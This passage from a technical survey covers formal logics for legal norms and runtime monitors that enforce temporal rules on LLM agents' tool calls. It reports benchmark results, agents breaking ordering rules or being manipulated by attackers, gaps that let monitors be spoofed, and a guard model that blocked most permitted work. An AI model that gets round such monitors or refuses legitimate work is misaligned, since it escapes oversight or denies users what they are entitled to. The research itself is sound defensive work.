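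Their method then adds the sanction to every state with a violation, so that a designer can test whether the sanctions deter violations. For the Privacy Act, the designer could check whether there is a run in which a company illegally obtains medical information and pays at most one fine. This kind of check is PSPACE-complete for a single agent.

A sanction differs from a repair. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice*, by Mellema and Dignum, illustrates this with littering in a plaza. The repair is to pick up the rubbish. Littering also activates a second norm, which sets a deadline for the repair and imposes a fine for missing it. The paper labels each violation with its norm, agent and time, so a person who litters twice has two violations to repair. In the Privacy Act, destroying the information is a repair, and a fine would be a sanction.

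De Giacomo and colleagues stay closer to LTL. They let a formula refer to the monitor's verdict on another formula, and their software translates the result into LDLf, a more expressive relative of LTLf. A compensation rule has the form "if a is permanently violated, b must hold". This simple form is satisfied even if b held only before the violation, so they add a reactive version that requires b to hold afterwards. In their ticket example, a customer who has both received a ticket and cancelled the booking must then return the ticket.

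This works for one violation, but the verdict "violated for good" never changes. Suppose a company illegally collects personal information, destroys it and then collects more. The second collection does not change the verdict on the ban, and the earlier destruction already satisfies the compensation rule. Each collection therefore needs its own propositions, as each insurance claim did in the earlier examples.

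Checking such secondary duties takes care, because a system that never breaks its primary duty never triggers them and so satisfies them vacuously. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes a test that finds the states in which the agent would have broken its primary duty and checks from there whether the secondary duty holds.

*Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026) treats an obligation as a fact that actions can switch on and off, so it can be in force whether or not anyone fulfils it. The paper leaves violations and the obligations that repair them to future work.

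### Provisions that refer to each other

Dinesh, Joshi and colleagues (2008), in *Checking Traces for Regulatory Conformance*, extend LTL so that one provision can refer to another. They work with the US rules for blood banks, which include these two, in shortened form:

1. Except as specified in 2, every donation must be tested for hepatitis B.
2. Donations of source plasma need not be tested for hepatitis B.

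Together, the provisions imply that every donation except source plasma must be tested. Dinesh and colleagues advise against writing only this merged rule. In the full text, the first provision has six exceptions, which other provisions qualify further. A merged rule can be exponentially longer than the provisions it comes from.

They instead mark each provision as an obligation or a permission and keep the reference:

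- 1 (obligation): if donation(x) ∧ ¬by₂(¬F test(x)), then F test(x)
- 2 (permission): if donation(x) ∧ plasma(x), then ¬F test(x)

The expression by₂(…) means that the formula in brackets follows from provision 2. A run cannot breach a permission, and permissions matter only as exceptions to obligations.

To evaluate the references, the checker goes through each state. Wherever a provision's condition is true, the checker attaches the provision's conclusion to the state as a note, whether or not the conclusion comes true. A by-expression is true if the notes from the provision it refers to imply the formula in brackets. If the blood bank never tests a donation it should have tested, the run fails the check, but the note that the donation must be tested remains, so another rule about how to perform required tests can still rely on it.

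This is what N3 lacked. In the same style, the Privacy Act becomes

- P (permission): if order, then personal
- S1 (obligation): if ¬by_P(personal), then ¬personal
- S3 (obligation): if ¬by_P(personal), then ¬medical

The disputed run contains no order, so P attaches no note. S1 and S3 both apply in state 1, and the company breaks both. Parliament's new exception for consent would be another permission. A reference can also cover a set of provisions, such as all the permissions under Section 1, and then neither S1 nor S3 has to change when the exception is added.

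Section 2 fits less well. One can write a duty to destroy information collected in violation of S1. But Dinesh and colleagues define a run as conforming only if it satisfies every obligation, so a company that collects the information and then destroys it still fails because of S1. The method would also need the reply's intermediate class.

References can also be circular. A provision that requires something exactly when it does not require it never gets a truth value, and the checker leaves it undetermined. Evaluating references generally takes a lot of computation, but those in the blood bank rules were simple enough for the software to replace each one with the condition of the provision it refers to. For provisions 1 and 2, this produces the merged rule automatically. A human still has to encode each provision, but software can combine them, so Governatori's objection that a human must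 do this reasoning first does not hold for every extension of LTL.

### Defeasible deontic logic

Governatori's preferred alternative is defeasible deontic logic, in which a rule supports its conclusion unless a stronger rule defeats it. As Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, define it, a theory consists of facts, rules and a superiority relation that ranks conflicting rules. The arrow ⇒O introduces an obligation and ⇒P a permission. The symbol ⊗ now joins a duty to the duty that replaces it after a violation. The Privacy Act can then be written with one rule for each norm:

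- r1: ⇒O ¬personal ⊗ destroy
- r2: order ⇒P personal
- r3: ⇒O ¬medical
- r4: permitted(personal) ⇒P medical

Here r2 is superior to r1, and r4 to r3. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) compares the reasoning to an argument. A conclusion holds only if a rule supporting it applies and every rule for the opposite conclusion either fails to apply or is defeated by a superior rule.

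In the disputed case there is no court order, so r2 does not apply and r1 forbids collecting personal information. The company collects it anyway, which triggers the duty to destroy it, and the company does so. The collection is still not permitted, so r4 does not apply and r3 forbids collecting medical information. The company has broken r3, and no compensation is available. With a court order, r2 would defeat r1, r4 would defeat r3, and both collections would be lawful.

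Parliament's drafters would add the exception for consent by writing one more rule, consent ⇒P personal, and ranking it above r1. Rule r4, unchanged, then extends the exception to medical information. A human still has to decide the ranking, but can do so locally.

The symbol ⊗ can also form longer chains. In the survey's example, a customer must pay an invoice within 7 days, or else pay with 5% interest within 15 days, or else with 10% interest within a month. The chain lists these options in order of preference. An LTL formula that joins them with "or" is satisfied by the same payments, but does not rank paying on time above paying late with interest.

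Horner and colleagues give an example of how defeasible rules keep exceptions separate. Under the Australian telecommunications code, a supplier may not close a complaint unless the consumer consents or one of three other clauses applies. A language model translated this clause so that the ban applied only if all four exceptions were absent. They marked the added condition as a mistake because the four permissions already override the ban, though it would have been needed in ordinary LTL. They also mention anecdotal estimates that an experienced person can encode only four or five pages of law a day.

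An act is weakly permitted if nothing prohibits it. *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations* (2013) reserves "strong permission" for acts that a norm explicitly permits, so the absence of a prohibition is not enough. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012) represents both. The difference would matter if parliament repealed the ban in Section 1 but kept the provision on court orders. Everyone would then have weak permission to collect personal information. If Section 3 refers to weak permission, they could collect medical information too. If it refers to strong permission, they would still need a court order. A formula that mentions only "order" encodes one of these readings without showing that there was a choice.

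Permitting one act can also implicitly permit others. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) includes dynamic permission, which covers an act if prohibiting it would prevent people from using an explicit permission. For example, a company's court order to collect personal information would be useless if the company could not store the information even briefly, so brief storage would be dynamically permitted.

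**Exceptions and breaches.** N3 treats a broken ban like a ban with an exception. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) gives a formal test for distinguishing the two. One obligation overrides another if they demand incompatible things, the first has a more specific condition, and that condition is compatible with fulfilling the second.

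Suppose a clinic must not keep a copy of a record, but must encrypt any copy it does keep. The second rule is more specific and its demand is incompatible with the first, but it applies only when the clinic breaks the first rule. It therefore does not override that rule, and keeping an encrypted copy is still a violation. A rule that the clinic must keep a copy during an epidemic is a true exception because it passes all three parts of the test: it is more specific, its demand is incompatible with the first rule, and an epidemic can occur while the clinic keeps no copy.

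*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) uses weights instead. Each norm has a positive weight that is added to a total when the norm is violated, and more specific norms can have higher weights so that an agent gives them priority. Suppose collecting personal information illegally has weight 5 and failing to destroy it has weight 2. A company that collects the information illegally has a total of 7 if it keeps it and 5 if it destroys it. Destroying it is better for any positive weights. But the total does not show the boundary between legal and illegal conduct, and when several norms interact, someone has to choose the weights carefully.

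As Waldner and colleagues define them, the rules contain no temporal operators, so whether the company destroyed the information before accessing it has to be supplied as a fact. LTL is well suited to establishing such facts. An LTL monitor could evaluate ¬access U destroy and pass the result to the defeasible rules, which would determine what it means legally.

Waldner and colleagues combine legal rules with planning in a simulation where a robot arm pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells. The centre cell is off limits unless a green sign permits entry, and a cube that enters illegally must leave for the nearest legal cell. In 400 runs, an arm that discarded any plan it predicted would break the law kept the cube out of illegal cells 64.7% of the time, 5.9 times as often as an arm without the rules. A safety margin for errors in perception raised this to 88.7%. When the researchers added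 a rule during a run that immediately put the robot in breach, the duty to repair the breach allowed it to recover without lowering its success rate.

Many of the remaining violations occurred because the software misjudged where the cube was or would end up, not because of the rules. Even the ban on the centre cell needed interpretation. It could apply to the cube's midpoint or to its whole base, and either at separate moments or along the entire path. The compliance rate depended heavily on these choices.

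## Ordering rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts through tool calls. The model writes the name of a tool and its arguments, other software runs the tool and returns the result, and the model then chooses its next call. Companies often want such an agent to follow a manual written for human staff, with rules such as "authenticate the user before opening the order". A model can overlook a rule, or a user can persuade it to ignore one, so several research groups now place a monitor between the model and its tools. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, calls temporal logic the dominant specification language in this field.

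### From tool calls to a trace

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, record each tool call as an event with four parts: the tool, its arguments, the relevant facts in the company's database just before the call, and the tool's output. The trace is the sequence of these events. Propositions are tests on an event. For example, "authenticate" is true where the agent looked up a customer and the lookup succeeded, and "open" is true where it requested the details of an order. The rule is then a precedence constraint:

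¬open W authenticate

Like the hospital rule about consent, this formula does not specify whose order the agent opens. With c for a customer and o for an order, a better version is

G ∀c, o ((open(o) ∧ owner(c, o)) → O authenticate(c)).

In one test by Kamath and colleagues, a customer gave an order number and asked to return a camera. The agent opened the order immediately and disclosed its details, although a guard called DynaGuard was checking its calls. DynaGuard is itself a language model, which judges whether calls follow a written policy. A monitor for the formula would decide as follows:

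| Proposed call | Earlier events | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| open the customer's order | none | block |
| look up the customer by email | none | execute |
| open the customer's order | authenticate | execute |
| open a stranger's order | authenticate, open | block |

The monitor decides whether to allow each proposed call by provisionally adding it to the trace. If the result would be "violated for good", the tool does not run, and the model gets a message instead. This works well for precedence constraints because the agent breaches them by making a call, and the monitor checks each call before it runs. A condition on the call's output is harder to enforce because the output exists only after the tool has run, and by then the tool may have done something irreversible.

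Many practical rules seem to suit this method. *Agentproof* (2026) describes a tool for checking agents' workflows and reports that all 15 practical safety policies it examined were safety properties of the kind the tool's monitors support.

### Is there still a lawful continuation?

Agent-C, a system by Kamath and colleagues, has the predicates "Before" for precedence and "After" for response, both with conditions on the arguments. It translates the rules and the trace so far into first-order logic. A solver then searches for a complete trace that begins with the trace so far, includes the proposed call and satisfies every rule. If none exists, Agent-C rejects the call. Because the solver checks all the rules together, it can also detect conflicts between them.

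After a rejection, Agent-C has the model generate another call. With an open-weight model, Agent-C can discard the rejected words and resume from an earlier point in the text, but it has to resubmit the whole prompt to a commercial model behind a web interface.

Kamath and colleagues tested the system on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. They added 17 tasks in each domain where the user seeks something the policy forbids. Conformance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The 77.4% matches an average over all 199 tasks, but conformance varied widely between tasks. The table gives the results for Claude.

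| Tasks | Conformed without Agent-C | Completed without | Completed with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Ordinary airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| Forbidden goal, retail | 23.5% | – | – |
| Forbidden goal, airline | 47.1% | – | – |

A task counts as completed only if the run also followed the rules, so some of the gain in completed tasks may come from runs that would previously have finished the task by breaking a rule.

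The comparison with other guards used open-weight models. On ordinary retail tasks, Qwen3-32B without a guard conformed in 37.7% of runs and completed 25.5% of the tasks. With DynaGuard, conformance rose to 77.1% but completion fell to 9.6%. AgentSpec, which applies handwritten rules to particular calls, achieved 84.1% conformance and 37.4% completion, while Agent-C achieved 100% and 53.3%. On the airline tasks, however, AgentSpec completed slightly more than Agent-C (38.7% against 35.8%). Agent-C also took longer than the unguarded agent, averaging 480 seconds per ordinary task compared with 333 seconds.

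*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) gives one reason why language models are weak at judging order. In its experiments on artificial traces, models became less accurate as the relevant events were further apart and as the number of rules or propositions grew. A solver or an automaton may take longer in such cases, but its result is still correct.

Agent-C provides less support for response constraints. If the model tries to finish while an "After" duty is still open, the run ends with an error. The company learns that a duty was not met, but the agent gets no further chance to meet it.

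### Warning, blocking and stopping

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) separates the two kinds of rule. Before each call, its software checks the rules that a partial trace can already violate. It checks a rule such as G(search → F cite), which requires a citation after every search, only when the run ends. The software then computes a compliance score, which is the share of rules satisfied, weighted by importance.

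Seven models were tested on 12 artificial procedures that require between 2 and 50 tool calls. The tools do simple arithmetic under names such as "tool_a", so a model cannot rely on general knowledge. "Block-and-warn" blocks a violating call and warns the model, but lets the same call through if the model repeats it. "Soft-block" is harsher because it ends the run after three violations of the same rule. Each score in the table is an average over 360 runs.

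| Model | No blocking | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block-and-warn improved compliance for five of the seven models. The two that got worse, Qwen3-Next-80B and Qwen3.5-397B, had the highest baseline scores. Soft-block reduced compliance for three models compared with no blocking, because a run that ends early cannot satisfy the remaining rules.

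Order was the hardest part of the procedures. Without blocking, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right final answer in 94% of runs but satisfied only 15% of the rules on the overall sequence of calls, a failure that checking only the answers would have missed. The score can also serve as a training signal. After Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a reward based half on compliance, its score on the full benchmark rose from 0.562 to 0.775 and its correct answers rose from 13% to 57%.

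They warn that blocking can itself do harm. Suppose the monitor stops a run after the agent has cancelled a customer's old flight but before it has booked the new one. The customer is left without a flight, even though the agent has broken no further rule.

### "Done" only after the duty

Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, go further with response constraints. Their system tracks open duties during the run and refuses to let the agent finish while one remains. The running example is a manual for booking business trips, which requires the agent to check the distance before any booking:

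¬(booktrain ∨ bookflight) W checkdistance

The system tracks each route separately, so checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago does not permit a booking to Montreal. The agent must also eventually make the booking the user asked for. This requirement is written F booked, where "booked" is true only when the booking tool confirms success.

An agent ends its run by calling a special tool, "done". This gives the monitor something to block. On a run that ends with "done", F booked is true exactly if a booking comes before that call, so the monitor can enforce

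¬done W booked.

"Eventually booked" has become "done only after booked". The same works for a duty that arises during the run. If each request requires a booking at or after it, the monitor can enforce

G(request → (¬done W booked)).

G(request → (¬done W booked)) agrees with G(request → F booked) on any run where "done" occurs only as the last event. If a booking follows a request, it comes before "done", so ¬done W booked is true at the request. Conversely, if ¬done W booked is true at a request, a booking must come before "done", because "done" does occur later. This turns the response constraint into a precedence constraint that restarts after each request. The agent can break it only by calling "done" before the booking, and the monitor can refuse that call.

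The table follows the example of a trip from Toronto to Chicago, with a premature "done" added.

| Proposed call | Decision | Booking duty afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| book a train | block: distance not checked | open |
| check the distance (700 km) | execute | open |
| done | refuse: no booking yet | open |
| book business class | block: no urgent reason | open |
| book economy class (confirmed) | execute | fulfilled |
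| done | accept | fulfilled |

A separate solver checks the arguments, such as the class of travel.

The equivalence holds only if the run ends with "done". An agent that keeps checking the distance never violates ¬done W booked, but it never books anything either, so real systems need a limit. In the main tests, agents could make 40 calls, and MENTOR stopped refusing "done" after 25 even if duties were still open. MENTOR can therefore remind the agent of a response constraint and delay a breach, but it cannot rule one out.

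When MENTOR blocks a call, it names the rule and suggests a call that would comply. This advice seems to matter. In one business-class task, AgentSpec blocked the forbidden booking in 13 of 20 runs without suggesting an alternative, and five runs ended with no flight. In another run, DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row because it had misread the manual.

Anand and colleagues use a strict measure, the share of tasks in which all five attempts succeed. These are the results for the two commercial models on the benchmark MANTRA:

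| Domain | GPT-5.4 mini alone | With MENTOR | Haiku 4.5 alone | With MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| Retail | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

The gains range from 3 to 27 percentage points. The standard errors are 5 to 8 points, so Haiku's 3-point gain in retail may well be due to chance.

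The share of tasks with at least one success in five attempts fell in five of the eight cases, for example from 95% to 86% for GPT-5.4 mini in Sneaky Sasquatch. Haiku in retail was a clear exception, rising from 42% to 60%. Agents seem mainly to become more reliable at tasks they could already do some of the time.

Anand and colleagues compared MENTOR with other guards only on open-weight models. In the Operations domain, Gemma 4 without a guard succeeded in all five attempts on 51% of tasks. That share was 28% with DynaGuard, 47% with Progent (which has a language model write access rules during the run), 62% with AgentSpec and 72% with MENTOR.

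### A game against the environment

An agent chooses its calls but not their results. MENTOR therefore translates the rules into a game between the agent and its environment, which includes the tools and the people behind them. Each position in the game records what the rules still require, much like the remainders in the rewriting method. The agent picks a call, the environment picks the outcome, and the game moves to a new position. A violation leads to a dead end. The agent wins if it says "done" when no duty is open.

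The usual way to solve such a game is to work backwards from the dead end. A call is unsafe if some reply from the environment leads to a lost position, and a position is lost if every call from it is unsafe. Avoiding lost positions does not guarantee that the agent fulfils a duty, since it could move among safe positions forever. MENTOR therefore also marks calls that make progress on an open duty. The agent may still choose any other safe call, but gets a reminder if it does.

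The game is stricter than Agent-C's solver because it requires that the agent can guarantee compliance, while the solver checks only that a lawful continuation exists. Suppose a shop requires an agent that opens an order to get the customer's confirmation before it finishes. The solver would let the agent open the order, because the customer may confirm. A monitor that required a guarantee would never let the agent open an order, because the customer may leave without confirming.

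The duty to book a trip has the same problem, because no strategy guarantees F booked if the booking tool can fail every time. Anand and colleagues point out that a failed attempt does not fulfil the duty, and that if the manual waives the duty in some circumstances, the formula has to include those circumstances, as in F(booked ∨ waived). Another solution, as with safe commitments, is to require only what the agent controls, such as asking for confirmation.

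A third solution is to write down what the agent may expect from others. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) splits each rule into an assumption about the environment and a guarantee by the agent. If the shop's rule assumes that the customer answers, a customer who leaves breaks that assumption, so the agent has not broken its guarantee. The paper's system, ContrAgent, keeps a response duty pending during the session, reminds the agent of it at the end, and records a failure if the agent still does not act.

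ContrAgent's results also show how much a guard can reduce the work an agent completes. Xiao and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on 40 tasks in each of seven customer service domains. "Safety" is the share of forbidden tasks correctly blocked, and "success" is the share of permitted tasks completed.

| Method | Success | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
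| Second language model as judge | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The judge was as safe as ContrAgent, but it achieved this by blocking most of the permitted work as well.

### What 100% conformance means

Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace complies with their formulas, it still complies after any call that Agent-C allows. A score of 100% therefore confirms that the software does what they proved. It is not evidence that the formulas express the shop's rules, and two of their examples suggest that formulas can fail to do so.

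The shop's policy lets an agent identify a customer by email, or by name and postcode. The example formula accepts only the email lookup, so it would block an agent that used the name and postcode. The policy also limits refunds to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Kamath and colleagues call the formula for this rule a faithful translation, but it accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card", without checking that the card exists or belongs to the customer. A refund to somebody else's gift card would therefore satisfy the formula, and only a check inside the refund tool could stop it.

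High conformance is also weak evidence of useful work. An agent that makes no calls satisfies every precedence constraint, and even with Agent-C, Claude completed fewer than half of the airline tasks. These monitors do not cover everything an agent does. MENTOR checks tool calls but not what the agent writes to a customer, so an agent could follow every rule on bookings and still give false advice.

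The verdict also depends on which model interprets the events. Some tools return ordinary text, and MENTOR uses a second language model to turn it into propositions such as "the distance is below 500 km". With the same formulas, the open-weight agent Qwen3 succeeded in all three attempts on 80% of the Sneaky Sasquatch tasks when GPT-4.1 was the second model, but on only 2% when Llama 3.1 was.

### Translating manuals with language models

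Writing formulas by hand is slow, and the experiments with students and researchers showed that it is prone to error. Language models can now produce a formula in seconds, but checking it is harder. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) counts a translation as accurate only if it is equivalent to the formula the user intended, since a formula can be well-formed LTL and still mean something else. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) notes that people without training in formal methods struggle to tell whether a formula means what they intended, so it considers giving them short explanations and timeline diagrams of each formula.

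Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write Agent-C rules from a plain-English policy. On the ordinary retail tasks with Qwen3-8B, these rules and the handwritten ones both gave 100% conformance and a 42.1% task completion rate. The two sets were not identical, because Claude tended to add superfluous checks. Despite the equal scores, they could give different results in situations that the tasks never produce.

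MENTOR uses three language models to translate a manual into formulas. One writes the formulas. Another writes short runs from the manual and labels each as compliant or not. Software checks the runs against the formulas and compares the results with the labels. The first two models revise their work until the results and labels match or they reach a limit, and the third settles any remaining disagreements. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement does not prove the formulas complete or correct. Two models could, for instance, misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way.

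Qwen3's results depended heavily on which model wrote the formulas. It succeeded in all three attempts on 64% of Operations tasks with formulas by Claude Opus 5 and 68% with formulas by GPT-5.5, but on 34% with formulas by a Claude Sonnet model or Qwen3.8.

*LTLGuard* (2026) improves the accuracy of smaller models by forcing their output to be syntactically valid and supplying relevant worked examples. The improvement is largest for models with little knowledge of LTL. The paper also notes that an evaluation it uses for comparison accepts only the expert's reading of an ambiguous sentence. Such scores may understate a model's ability, since other sensible readings get no credit.

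This effect can be large in access control, the rules on who may do what. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), the models' output exactly matched the reference for 30% to 64% of sentences, but was faithful to the text for 95.7%. The paper also reports that when the developers of an earlier system planted errors in correct policies, the system's five automatic tests caught only 9.2% of the errors. A test suite for LTL formulas could have similar gaps, though these policies are not LTL formulas.

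### When the trace lacks the history

One study found that temporal rules can add almost nothing. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks, AgentDojo and STAC, in which attackers try to manipulate agents into harmful actions. They used MonPoly, an existing monitor for metric first-order temporal logic, and five general rules such as

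G(delete → O approved).

The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks in AgentDojo and 71.8% of the attacks in STAC. They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs (29.3%), too many for a monitor that blocks calls automatically.

The AgentDojo runs contain no approvals, because the user's only turn is the opening instruction. O approved is therefore always false, and the rule reduces to G ¬delete. A list of forbidden words would give the same verdicts. STAC records very few approvals. Neither benchmark records times, so rules with deadlines cannot be tested on them either.

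The result was better where the trace did contain relevant history. For bank transfers, Kekatos and colleagues replaced the approval requirement with a rule that the payee must already appear in the account's records. This reduced false alarms from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79% to 70%. That comparison included only 25 harmless runs, but across 700 harmless runs by different models, the new rule removed 75 false alarms.

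A rule about past events is reliable only if the record of those events is accurate. Outsiders can influence some of the text an agent reads, and the monitor may wrongly treat that text as an account record. Kekatos and colleagues therefore counted a payee as known only if it came from a lookup the agent itself had made. This stopped the form of manipulation they tested without reducing detection or adding false alarms.

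Ordinary customer-service runs contain more of the history that ordering rules check. In 52.5% of 1,980 recorded τ-bench runs, the customer explicitly gave permission before the agent made a change, so a rule that requires approval would distinguish between runs. Because τ-bench does not label attacks, it cannot be used to measure how many the rule would catch.
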